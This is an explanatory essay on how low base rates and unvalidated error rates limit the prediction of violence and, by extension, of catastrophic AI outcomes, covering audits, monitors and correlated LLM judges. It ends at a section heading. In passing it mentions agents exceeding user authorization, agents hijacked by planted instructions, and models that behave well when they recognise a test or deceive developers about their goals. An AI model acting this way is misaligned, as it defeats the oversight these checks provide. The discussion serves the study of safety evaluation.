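# Low base rates and unvalidated predictors of catastrophic AI outcomes

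## How rarity limits the prediction of violence

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on a scale that has not yet occurred, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Companies, governments and researchers try to estimate how likely one is by testing AI models for dangerous abilities, monitoring models in use, commissioning audits, building risk models and asking experts for probabilities. Each of these is a predictor, which is anything people use to estimate how likely an outcome is.

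Most alarms are false when an outcome is rare, even if the predictor is good, and nobody can measure how good a predictor is if the outcome has never happened. Both problems affect predictors of catastrophic AI outcomes. Psychologists and psychiatrists have dealt with the first since the 1950s, because they have to judge which patients or prisoners will become violent or kill themselves, and most never do. Their work provides the vocabulary and arithmetic for thinking about AI catastrophes. But they had many cases of the outcomes they were trying to predict, and researchers who study AI catastrophe have none.

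### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its patients will assault someone in the year after discharge. The share who do is the base rate. A base rate always belongs to a stated group, a stated outcome and a stated period, and it moves when any of the three changes. Staff score each patient on a risk scale and flag everyone above a cutoff. A year later they can work out four numbers:

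- Sensitivity is the share of the violent patients whom the scale had flagged.
- Specificity is the share of the non-violent patients whom it had left unflagged. The remainder, one minus specificity, is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the flagged patients who became violent.
- Negative predictive value is the share of the unflagged patients who did not.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test correctly classifies patients whose later behavior is already known. A doctor deciding on a discharge knows whether the patient was flagged but not what the patient will do, and so needs the predictive values, which give the probability that the flag, or its absence, is right. The two kinds of measure are easy to confuse. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed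 in the 1950s that their colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, converts one into the other. The probability that a flagged patient is a true case equals the probability that a true case gets a flag, times the base rate, divided by the probability that anyone at all gets a flag. Flags come from two places. True cases contribute the base rate times the sensitivity, and everyone else contributes the remaining share of patients times the false positive rate. Writing P for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

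PPV = (P × Se) ÷ (P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp))

The base rate affects the number of both true and false positives, so a positive result from the same test can be much more reliable in one setting than in another. Vrieze (2016) gives an example in the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, using a test with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90%. In a clinic where 25% of patients have the disorder, about 74% of those who test positive have it, compared with about 8% in a clinic where 1% of patients have the disorder.

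A test with a low figure of this kind can still be useful. Vrieze also writes the rule in terms of odds: the odds after a positive result are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to the false positive rate. This likelihood ratio is 8.75 in both clinics. Matthews (2025) gives a cancer screening example in which only 4 of 104 positive results are genuine, but a positive result still multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.5. Likelihood ratios from independent tests can be multiplied together. If a second test in Vrieze's low-rate clinic had a ratio of 14, a patient positive on both would have a slightly better than even chance of having the disorder. But Vrieze notes that tests which are both valid and independent are rare, and two tests that err on the same patients add much less information than multiplying their ratios suggests.

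Three further terms describe a predictor as a whole. Discrimination is how well it ranks true cases above non-cases. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violent patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violent one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0, whatever the base rate. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many predictions. If a scale is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk become violent. A scale that doubled everyone's true risk would rank patients perfectly but be badly calibrated. Validation means checking a predictor against outcomes that were not used to build it. Without validation, a scale's apparent accuracy may only reflect peculiarities of the patients it was built on.

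### When a valid test adds errors

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test should produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone, which means giving everyone the more common label. If one patient in ten is psychotic, a clinician who calls nobody psychotic is right nine times in ten without a test. Meehl and Rosen complained that nobody could tell whether most published tests met this standard, because test developers almost never reported base rates.

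Many tests are no more accurate than predicting the more common outcome for everyone. *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) gives the example of a test sign that picks up 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly marks 15% of the others, in a setting where 10% of patients are psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, the sign misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and wrongly marks 135 of the 900 who are not. That makes 150 errors, while a clinician who calls nobody psychotic makes 100. The sign is valid in the ordinary sense, since it appears almost six times as often in psychotic patients as in others, but using it adds 50 errors.

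The condition under which this happens follows from the counting. Compared with flagging nobody, each true positive removes one error and each false positive adds one. For an outcome that affects fewer than half the group, then, a test lowers the total only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which is to say only if its positive predictive value is above one half. Solving for the base rate gives a threshold:

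P must exceed (1 − Sp) ÷ (Se + 1 − Sp)

For Meehl's sign the threshold is 15%, and the clinic's base rate was 10%. (When the outcome affects more than half the group the argument runs in mirror image, and the test has to beat calling everyone a case.)

Improving a test can backfire for the same reason. In another of Meehl's examples, researchers revise an index of schizophrenia so that it detects an extra 20% of schizophrenic patients, while its false positive rate rises by only five percentage points. If one patient in ten has schizophrenia, the revision adds 20 correct detections and 45 false alarms per 1,000 patients.

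Real test data show the same pattern. Vrieze tabulates results for the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. At a base rate of 45%, a cutoff of 90 classified 82% of people correctly, while predicting the more common outcome for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. At a base rate of 16%, the same cutoff classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for predicting the more common outcome. Raising the cutoff to 100 increased the scale's accuracy only to the same 84%.

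The argument so far treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as Meehl noted in a footnote. Anyone who can say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss can put that ratio into the inequality. In the psychosis example, the sign becomes worth using once a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Vrieze shows how much the answer depends on these weights, using invented losses for a suicidal patient whose risk of suicide is 1%. If an unprevented suicide is a loss of 225 units and a needless admission a loss of 100, admitting such patients has an expected loss of 99 and sending them home 2.25. If the losses are 1,000 and 1, sending them home has an expected loss of 10 and admitting them 0.99. Meehl and Rosen's result is therefore about the number of errors. It doesn't settle whether avoiding a rare and terrible outcome is worth many false alarms, though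 anyone who thinks it is needs to know roughly how many there would be.

### The number needed to detain

In violence prediction a false alarm can mean a person locked up for something they would never have done. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, put the cost in those terms. He asked how many flagged patients a hospital would have to hold in order to prevent one violent act. This number needed to detain is one divided by the positive predictive value. (It takes for granted that each violent patient commits one act and that detention would prevent it.)

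Buchanan's example was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which calculates a score from known risk factors. In the validation study he used, it had an AUC of 0.75, with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.63 at the chosen cutoff. The formula above then gives the following results for every 1,000 patients.

| Base rate of violence | Violent patients flagged | Non-violent patients flagged | Positive predictive value | Number needed to detain |
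|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 124 | 307 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 73 | 333 | 18% | 5.6 |
| 3.6% | 26 | 357 | 7% | 15 |

Buchanan rounds the middle figure to five. At a base rate of 10%, the hospital would have to hold ten people to prevent one act if it used no scale, so the VRAG nearly halves the number. The reduction is about the same at every low base rate because the VRAG's likelihood ratio is close to 2, so a flag roughly doubles the odds of violence, which remain small when violence is rare.

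The base rates at the top and bottom of the table come from real studies. In the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, 17% of the sample reported being violent in the previous 12 months, whether or not anyone was hurt. The 3.6% comes from CATIE, a trial of antipsychotic drugs, and covers assaults over six months that involved a weapon or caused serious injury. Part of the difference comes from the shorter period and the different group of people, but much of it comes from counting only serious violence. Serious violence is rarer, so a predictor's flags are least often correct for the acts most worth preventing. The number needed to detain would be far higher for the killing of a stranger, which is far rarer still.

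Buchanan calculated that, at the 3.6% base rate, raising the VRAG's sensitivity by 20% would lower the number needed to detain only from 15 to 13 (the formula gives 12.3). Even if the instrument caught every violent patient, 11 people would have to be detained to prevent one act. Only 36 of the 1,000 patients are violent, and finding more of them does not reduce the 357 false alarms.

At this base rate, making flags more accurate depends mostly on raising specificity, the share of non-violent patients left unflagged, though Buchanan's example does not show this. For a flag to be right half the time, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from the VRAG's 63% to about 97%, cutting the false alarms from 357 to 26. Buchanan saw little prospect of such an improvement. Combining several instruments did not seem to help, and the modest gains in published accuracy between 1970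 and 2000 might have come from better study methods. He also raised the possibility that violence is partly a matter of chance in the individual case, so that if the same year could run again, different patients would offend. If so, accuracy has a limit that more information about the patient cannot raise.

### What the reviews found

Buchanan's table is based on one validation study of one scale. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled the evidence on nine widely used instruments, some of which compute a score by formula while others structure a clinician's judgement. The review covered 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people, of whom 5,879 (23.7%) offended over an average of just over four years.

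That overall rate covers offending of every kind. For the instruments meant to predict violence, the median base rate across samples was higher, at 32%. Of the people they rated moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to commit a violent offence, and of those rated low risk, 91% did not. Sensitivity was 92% and specificity 36%. With a 32% base rate, Bayes' rule gives positive and negative predictive values of 40% and 91%, almost the same as those the review observed.

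So even though a third of the sample became violent, most of the people flagged did not. By Meehl and Rosen's count, the instruments do worse than the base rate alone. In 1,000 such people they would make about 460 errors, while a clinician who called nobody violent would make 320. This comparison is slightly unfair because Fazel and colleagues deliberately grouped moderate risk with high risk, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. They thought the best use of the instruments might be to screen out people at low risk. For this use they devised a counterpart to the number needed to detain, the number of low-risk people a hospital could discharge before one violent act occurs. The median was ten. They rejected using these scores as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

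A high negative predictive value is impressive only if it is well above the proportion of people who stay non-violent overall. At a base rate of 32%, that proportion is 68%, and it rises to 91% among people rated low-risk, so the rating is informative. Where violence is rare, the negative predictive value is high almost regardless of how well the rating predicts.

A Swedish study shows how a very low base rate affects both positive and negative predictions. Singh, Grann and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, used national registers to follow 13,806 people with schizophrenia after they left hospital. The researchers used half of this group to build a checklist of five items: male sex, a previous conviction, young age, alcohol abuse and drug abuse. In that half, 6,645 people could be followed for a full year, and 47 of them were convicted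 of violence in that time. Flagging everyone with two or more items identified 41 of the 47, but also 4,245 people who had no such conviction, so about 1% of the flags were right. Six of the 2,359 unflagged people were convicted, which gives a negative predictive value above 99%, but 99.3% of all those followed for the year had no conviction for violence either.

Stricter cutoffs did not make the flag useful. Only 221 people had all five items, and three of them had a conviction within the year, while the flag missed the other 44 violent patients. Lengthening the period helped more. Over five years the base rate rose to 4% and the positive predictive value to between 5% and 6%, though discrimination barely changed (an AUC of 0.67 at one year and 0.69 at five). Singh and colleagues then tested the checklist on three separate groups drawn from the other half of the patients, and it performed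 much the same. This was proper validation, but a lenient test, since the new patients came from the same country, registers and years.

Most of the field's evidence is weaker than this. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 instruments in 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. They judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Nineteen studies had fewer than 100 participants. Forty-one gave the AUC as their only measure of performance, nine gave sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, and only one reported calibration. Without calibration, nobody can tell whether 20%, 10% or 40% of the people a scale rates at "20% risk" will become violent. Singh, Fazel and colleagues, in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, report that validation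 studies often leave out how many of the people rated high risk became violent, which is the number a court or hospital would most want.

The available pooled AUCs for violent reoffending were middling, ranging from 0.64 to 0.72 across the four instruments with enough good validations. The VRAG's was 0.69, a little below the 0.75 in Buchanan's example. Specificities ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, well below the 0.97 that a scale with the VRAG's sensitivity would need at a base rate of 3.6%. Ogonah and colleagues acknowledge that their bias checklist, designed for general medicine, may be too strict for research on crime. They also point out that a prediction can affect the outcome, a problem that better statistics would not remove. Staff who see a high score may supervise the patient more closely or continue treatment. If the patient then does no harm, the record shows a false positive, but not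 whether the prediction was wrong or the precaution worked.

### Rare outcomes and outcomes with no instances

Despite these faults, the error rates of the violence instruments have been measured, because thousands of people did offend and a larger number did not. Reviewers can therefore report that the instruments flag 92% of future offenders and clear 36% of the rest. They can also notice when calibration is missing, ask for it, and expect that someone with a large enough register could supply it.

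Meehl described a more extreme case, an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients over eight years without a single suicide. He argued that if its psychologists had spent much of that time scoring suicide scales, the effort was of doubtful value, because only a nearly infallible test could be useful at a base rate so close to zero. The psychologists also could not have measured a scale's sensitivity from the clinic's files, which contained no suicides for it to flag. They could estimate it at a hospital where some patients had killed themselves, by counting how many of those patients the scale would have flagged, though the result might not apply to the clinic.

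No AI catastrophe has occurred anywhere, so a predictor's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, cannot be calculated. A record with no events is compatible with a base rate anywhere from negligible to uncomfortably high, depending on how long and how relevant the record is. Of the three quantities needed to calculate positive predictive value, ordinary observation can supply only specificity, by counting how often a predictor raises the alarm when no catastrophe follows. When an outcome is rare but its base rate and the predictor's error rates are known, decision-makers face a hard choice but have the numbers to make it. For AI catastrophe they lack two of the three numbers, and collecting more uneventful records will not supply the sensitivity.

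## Choosing the outcome and the base rate, and counting the false alarms

To work out how often a predictor of AI catastrophe will be wrong, researchers first have to define the outcome it predicts, the unit (the thing to which the outcome either happens or doesn't) and the period. In violence research the unit is a person, but the choice of outcome and period still changes the results. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues tested OxRec, a Swedish tool for predicting violent crime after prison, on people leaving English prisons (*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, 2023). Within two years 43% had reoffended, compared with 21% in the original Swedish data. Beaudry and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the definition of the outcome. Their count included people whom the police only suspected of violence, while the Swedish study counted only convictions.

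With AI, the same choices can change a probability by a factor of 250. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics' median rose to 30% for a broader outcome that included major population declines and very low well-being, over a period of a thousand years.

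### Four units of prediction

The unit causes more trouble for AI than for violence, because several are in use and "low base rate" means something different for each.

| Unit | What the base rate is | Example of a low rate | What that rate would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Share of conversations in which a stated harm occurs | 1 in 10 million | 100 cases in every billion conversations |
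| A model | Share of models with a dangerous trait | 1 in 1,000 | Probably no dangerous model among the next 20 |
| A year | Chance that a catastrophe begins in a given year | 1 in 500 | An 18% chance over a century |
| Human history | Chance that a catastrophe ever happens | 1 in 100 | A degree of belief, since there is only one history |

A per-conversation rate that sounds negligible can still produce many cases. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. With more than a billion people running agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per run could still produce many failures. Nobody could measure a rate of one in 1,000 models, because developers have built far fewer than 1,000 models at the frontier. A permanent loss of human control can happen only once, and its frequency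 in human history is zero until it happens, so calling its base rate low is stating a belief about a single case.

Converting a rate from one unit to another can mislead. Multiplying the failure rate per conversation by the number of conversations gives the average number of failures, but not how they are spread over time. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, there will be about one failure a day, and staff will soon notice. If they all fail in the same rare situation, and all encounter it at once, the average is still one a day, but the developer would typically see no failures for centuries and then a million on one day.

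### What researchers have for offenders and lack for AI

The English test of OxRec shows how much a validation study depends on its subjects. Beaudry and colleagues used police records to follow 1,770 people, all released from prison in a single year, for up to two years. In that time, 765 committed or were suspected of a violent offence. With these outcomes, the researchers could measure the tool's errors. At a cutoff of 40% risk, it had a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 54% and a positive predictive value of 56%. They also found that it was badly calibrated for England, where the real risk was two to three times what the tool predicted, and they could use the outcomes to correct this.

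Such a study needs many separate individuals whose offences are mostly unrelated. The traits it uses must also keep their meaning. OxRec predictors such as age and previous violent crime had similar effects in England and Sweden, even though the original data came from 47,326 people released between 2001 and 2009, according to *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, a Dutch test of the same tool. Finally, someone has to record the outcomes for long enough. The minimum for a validation study is 100 outcome events under the guideline that Beaudry and colleagues followed.

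AI models meet none of these conditions when the outcome is a catastrophe. A study that followed the guideline would need data on 100 catastrophes. A few companies release a few frontier models a year. Each model runs as millions of copies, but if the question is whether the model has a hidden goal, the copies count as one case, because either all of them have the goal or none do. Developers replace models every few months, so most would be replaced before a two-year follow-up ended, and a trait that predicted danger in one generation may not predict it in the next.

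Copies of a model are more useful when the unit is a conversation and the harm is small and common. Users' requests differ, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so a company can collect thousands of cases and count its monitor's mistakes, much as a criminologist would with predictions about offenders. This comparison fails when the unit is a model or a year, the units people usually use to discuss catastrophe.

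### Which past events count

Forecasters who have no AI catastrophes to count can borrow a base rate from another group of events, called the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that any event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). A released prisoner may be a man, a 40-year-old and a first offender, and each group reoffends at its own rate. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this problem affect most interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. *A Unifying Perspective* argues that there is no real problem, because people construct probabilities and an event has no single true one to find. Even if that is right, a forecaster still has to choose a class and defend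 the choice.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A prison service makes thousands of predictions and can see which grouping works best, but someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has just one case.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives an example of a borrowed base rate, that of mass death from any cause. Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, or about a 2% chance per year. Events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as frequent, which gives about a 0.2% chance per year of an event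 that kills 10% of humanity, or a 5% chance over 25 years.

Both figures are uncertain. Even if the underlying rate never changed, a count of 11 events is compatible with anything from about 1% to 4% a year. A rate of 0.2% a year implies only one expected event in five centuries, so the second figure depends mostly on the pattern Steinhardt fitted to smaller events. The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. With a looser definition (0.1% of the population, over any length of time), Steinhardt finds 51 events since 1500, about one a decade, but 80 since the year 0, about one every 25 years. Steinhardt suspects that the higher rate since 1500 mostly reflects better records. Starting in 1950 would give a lower rate, because there have been far fewer large wars and famines since then.

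It is unclear whether risk should be counted per year. Steinhardt points out that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before. If risk grew with the economy, recent decades should have had many more catastrophes than earlier ones. Steinhardt doubts that they did, but offers no detailed analysis. The same problem arises in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a method that treats past research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending largely on what counts as an attempt and how fast investment in research grows.

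A bigger disagreement is whether any of these classes applies to AI. All 11 of Steinhardt's events were wars, famines or epidemics. None of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a catastrophe of this size, so anyone who classes AI as a new technology will start with an estimate near zero. Steinhardt accepts that this should lower the estimate, but thinks AI has more in common with the things that did cause catastrophes. It can copy itself and adapt, as a pathogen does, and it may be able to coordinate on a large scale, as armies do. The historical record gives a 5% chance over 25 years, to which Steinhardt therefore adds ten percentage points for AI as a personal judgement.

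The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones after arriving. Some evidence supports the concerned group's comparison. Steinhardt reports that about 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with roughly 4% at the normal rate, and that human hunting was probably a major cause. But this evidence covers only one species' effect on others. Most predators do not exterminate their prey, and Steinhardt found no study of whether more intelligent species generally drive others extinct, so the concerned group's class has no measured frequency.

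In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried a range of reference classes and ways of combining them, and got probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. Freitas Groff still found this useful, because it gave a reason for concern that did not depend on speculation, and because most classes did not support a probability of extinction above one half. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion about such estimates in general in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. With a range this wide, a single historical base rate mostly reflects the choice of class. Anyone who uses one should name the class and show what a plausible alternative would give.

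### Counting the alarms

Once there is a base rate, even a provisional one, the next step is to count how many alarms would be false. The two examples below are invented and use Bayes' rule.

Suppose an audit for dangerous models has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A dangerous model here is one that would cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control if it had the chance. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, 1,000 audits would produce about one true alarm and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 1.8%. If one in ten is dangerous, 1,000 audits would produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. An alarm is more likely to be true than false only when the base rate is above about 5%.

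Second, suppose a monitor reads a billion conversations, 100 of which involve a serious attempt to cause mass death. Its sensitivity is 99% and its specificity 99.9%, which is far better than any violence scale. It catches 99 of the 100 attempts but also flags about a million harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in 10,000 is correct. At one minute per flag, one person would need about eight working years to check them all. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in every ten million harmless conversations.

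Police in Cardiff had a milder version of this problem in 2017, when they used face recognition at a football final to scan about 170,000 fans for people they were looking for. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports that the software flagged 2,470 people, of whom 2,297 were false matches. This means 93% of its flags were wrong, even though it wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

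AI companies have begun to publish their own error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks the company's programming agent from taking actions beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting shared code after a vague request to tidy up. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the monitor had a false positive rate of 0.4%. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that it should have blocked. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

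Anthropic gives no base rate for such actions, so its figures do not show what share of blocks are correct. If one action in 100 were out of bounds, about 68% of blocks would be correct, but at one in 1,000 only 17% would be. A false block is also more likely over a whole session than on a single action. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions in a session and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about one in three. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false block usually leads only to a retry, and the harms at stake are far smaller than a catastrophe.

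Published tests of monitors often hide the problem because researchers put many bad cases in their test sets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of detectors for agents that have gone wrong, in many cases because an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues also built their own detectors, one of which had an AUC of 0.88, better than the violence instruments in the reviews. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be right, or one true alert for every 12 false ones. With the same error rates, about 80% of its flags would be right in a test set that was half attacks.

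*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Between 97% and 99% of its detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. According to the paper, no real deployment fails that often, and at realistic failure rates most of the flags would be false.

The obvious remedy is to report results at a realistic base rate, but that requires an estimate of the rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an AI model's unethical actions before they happen, uses 8%. This is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which was the closest substitute available, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate. The reference class problem therefore arises even in an ordinary benchmark.

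Another remedy is to raise the base rate by testing a group in which the outcome is more common. Doctors do this when they order a test only for patients with symptoms. In the invented monitoring example, suppose a simple filter picked out the 1% of conversations that discuss dangerous pathogens or weapons, and 90 of the 100 true cases were among them. If the monitor read only those ten million conversations and kept the same error rates, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms instead of a million and catch 89 true cases instead of 99. Its error rates might well be higher in this group, because harmless conversations about pathogens are more similar to the true cases than most other conversations are.

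### When the base rate is the point in dispute

The argument that most alarms are false depends on the base rate being low. We know from hospital and court records that it is low for violence among discharged patients. It is also safe to assume for conversations, since most people aren't trying to cause mass death. But people disagree about the base rate for models, so saying that an alarm must be false because dangerous models are rare assumes what is in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the main differences between its two groups was how often they expected AI systems to develop goals that might lead to human extinction. Someone who expects one such model in 1,000 can dismiss a positive audit, while someone who expects one in ten should think the same result is probably correct.

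The number of alarms is evidence about the base rate. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the audit in the invented example should flag about one model in 20. If its errors are independent, five or more flags in 20 audits would then occur only about 0.3% of the time. An auditor who dismissed each of five flags as a false alarm would miss strong evidence that dangerous models are more common than assumed, or that the audit's specificity is lower than assumed.

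Models also differ from patients because they may all be dangerous for the same reason. Developers use similar training methods, and if those methods tend to produce a dangerous goal, most models could have it. A base rate of one in ten might then mean a 10% chance that nearly all models are dangerous and a 90% chance that nearly none are. In the first case the audit would flag about 18 models in 20, and in the second about one. Auditing 20 models could therefore come close to showing which case is true, even though a single alarm has a one-in-three chance of being false. This would fail if a harmless feature shared by all the models set off the audit every time.

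*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability hides this. Its example is a die with a star on one side and perhaps on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. An auditor could report results in the same way. If the base rate is between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the chance of danger after a positive result is between 1.8% and 67%. That range is awkward to give a decision-maker, but it is more accurate than either figure alone.

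The argument also assumes that the error rates are known. Even specificity, which is easier to measure than sensitivity, depends on which harmless cases the predictor is applied to. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the share of flags that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

The audit's sensitivity to dangerous models is still unknown, so an auditor who has measured only its specificity has more reason to trust an alarm than a pass. Suppose the true sensitivity is 50%, not 90%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous drops only from 1.8% to 1.0%. At a base rate of one in ten, the chance that a passed model is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 5.5%.

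### What a second test adds

If one alarm is not convincing, an auditor can test again, ideally with a test that makes different mistakes. The table below continues the invented audit and shows the chance that a model is dangerous after one positive result and after two. In the last column, the two tests make some of the same mistakes. The second test flags half of the harmless models that the first one flagged, whereas an independent test would flag only 5% of them.

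| Base rate | One positive | Two positives, independent tests | Two positives, overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% | 78% |

At the lowest base rate, an independent second test raises the chance more than tenfold, while the overlapping test less than doubles it. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 1.8% however often the auditor repeated it.

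Acting only when both tests are positive also means missing more dangerous models. Two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 90%, will both catch a dangerous model only 81% of the time. An auditor more concerned about misses can act when either test is positive, which catches 99% of dangerous models but nearly doubles the false alarms compared with a single test. The 99% figure also assumes that the tests are independent. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test may pass both, in which case the second test doesn't help catch it.

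Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai considered which of seven kinds of failure could affect each of seven AI safety techniques, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out audits and monitors, so it does not show how much the failures of audits and monitors overlap.

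Anthropic's monitor shows that a second check can help a great deal even when it uses the same information. A fast first stage, which Anthropic set to err on the side of blocking, wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage rereads the same input, reasoning step by step, and clears most of them. This lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. By these figures, the second stage multiplies the odds that a flagged action is really out of bounds by about 19. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because Anthropic adjusted the first stage using the same 52 cases on which it reports the misses.

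The second look worked because the first had been hasty. When both tests are already careful, the overlap can be large. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI models acting as judges that choose the better of two answers. They measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

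Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The formula also sets a ceiling of one divided by r, so at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that each err on 8% of questions would both err on about 0.6% by chance. These judges made the same mistake at 7.7 times the chance rate, or on roughly 5% of questions.

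Two other studies support the main point. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models. The studies differ on whether using models from different companies helps. The 2025 paper found that models from the same developer shared more errors, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models. In their tests, mixing leading models with weaker open ones did help, doubling the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But all three studies concern everyday judgements about text, and nobody knows whether errors in spotting a dangerous model overlap to the same degree.

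A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another has a worse version of the same difficulty, because the monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it watches. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists building monitors that fail independently of the agent as an unsolved problem. One approach is to give the monitor different information from the agent. In Anthropic's system, one layer scans the files and web pages that the agent reads for planted instructions. The monitor that approves actions never sees those pages, so text that fools the first layer cannot directly fool the second. Anthropic judges that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either one, but it does not report how often both fail on the same attack, which would show how independent they are.

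## Testing a detector when there are no confirmed cases to test it on

Every calculation about alarms needs a test's specificity and sensitivity. An auditor can estimate specificity from ordinary models, but estimating sensitivity requires models known to be dangerous. Much of the research concerns deception, because a model that misled its developers about its goals could cause a lasting loss of human control before anyone noticed. Nobody has a confirmed case of such a model, so researchers test deception detectors on substitutes, such as models they have told or trained to lie.

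### What ordinary models can show

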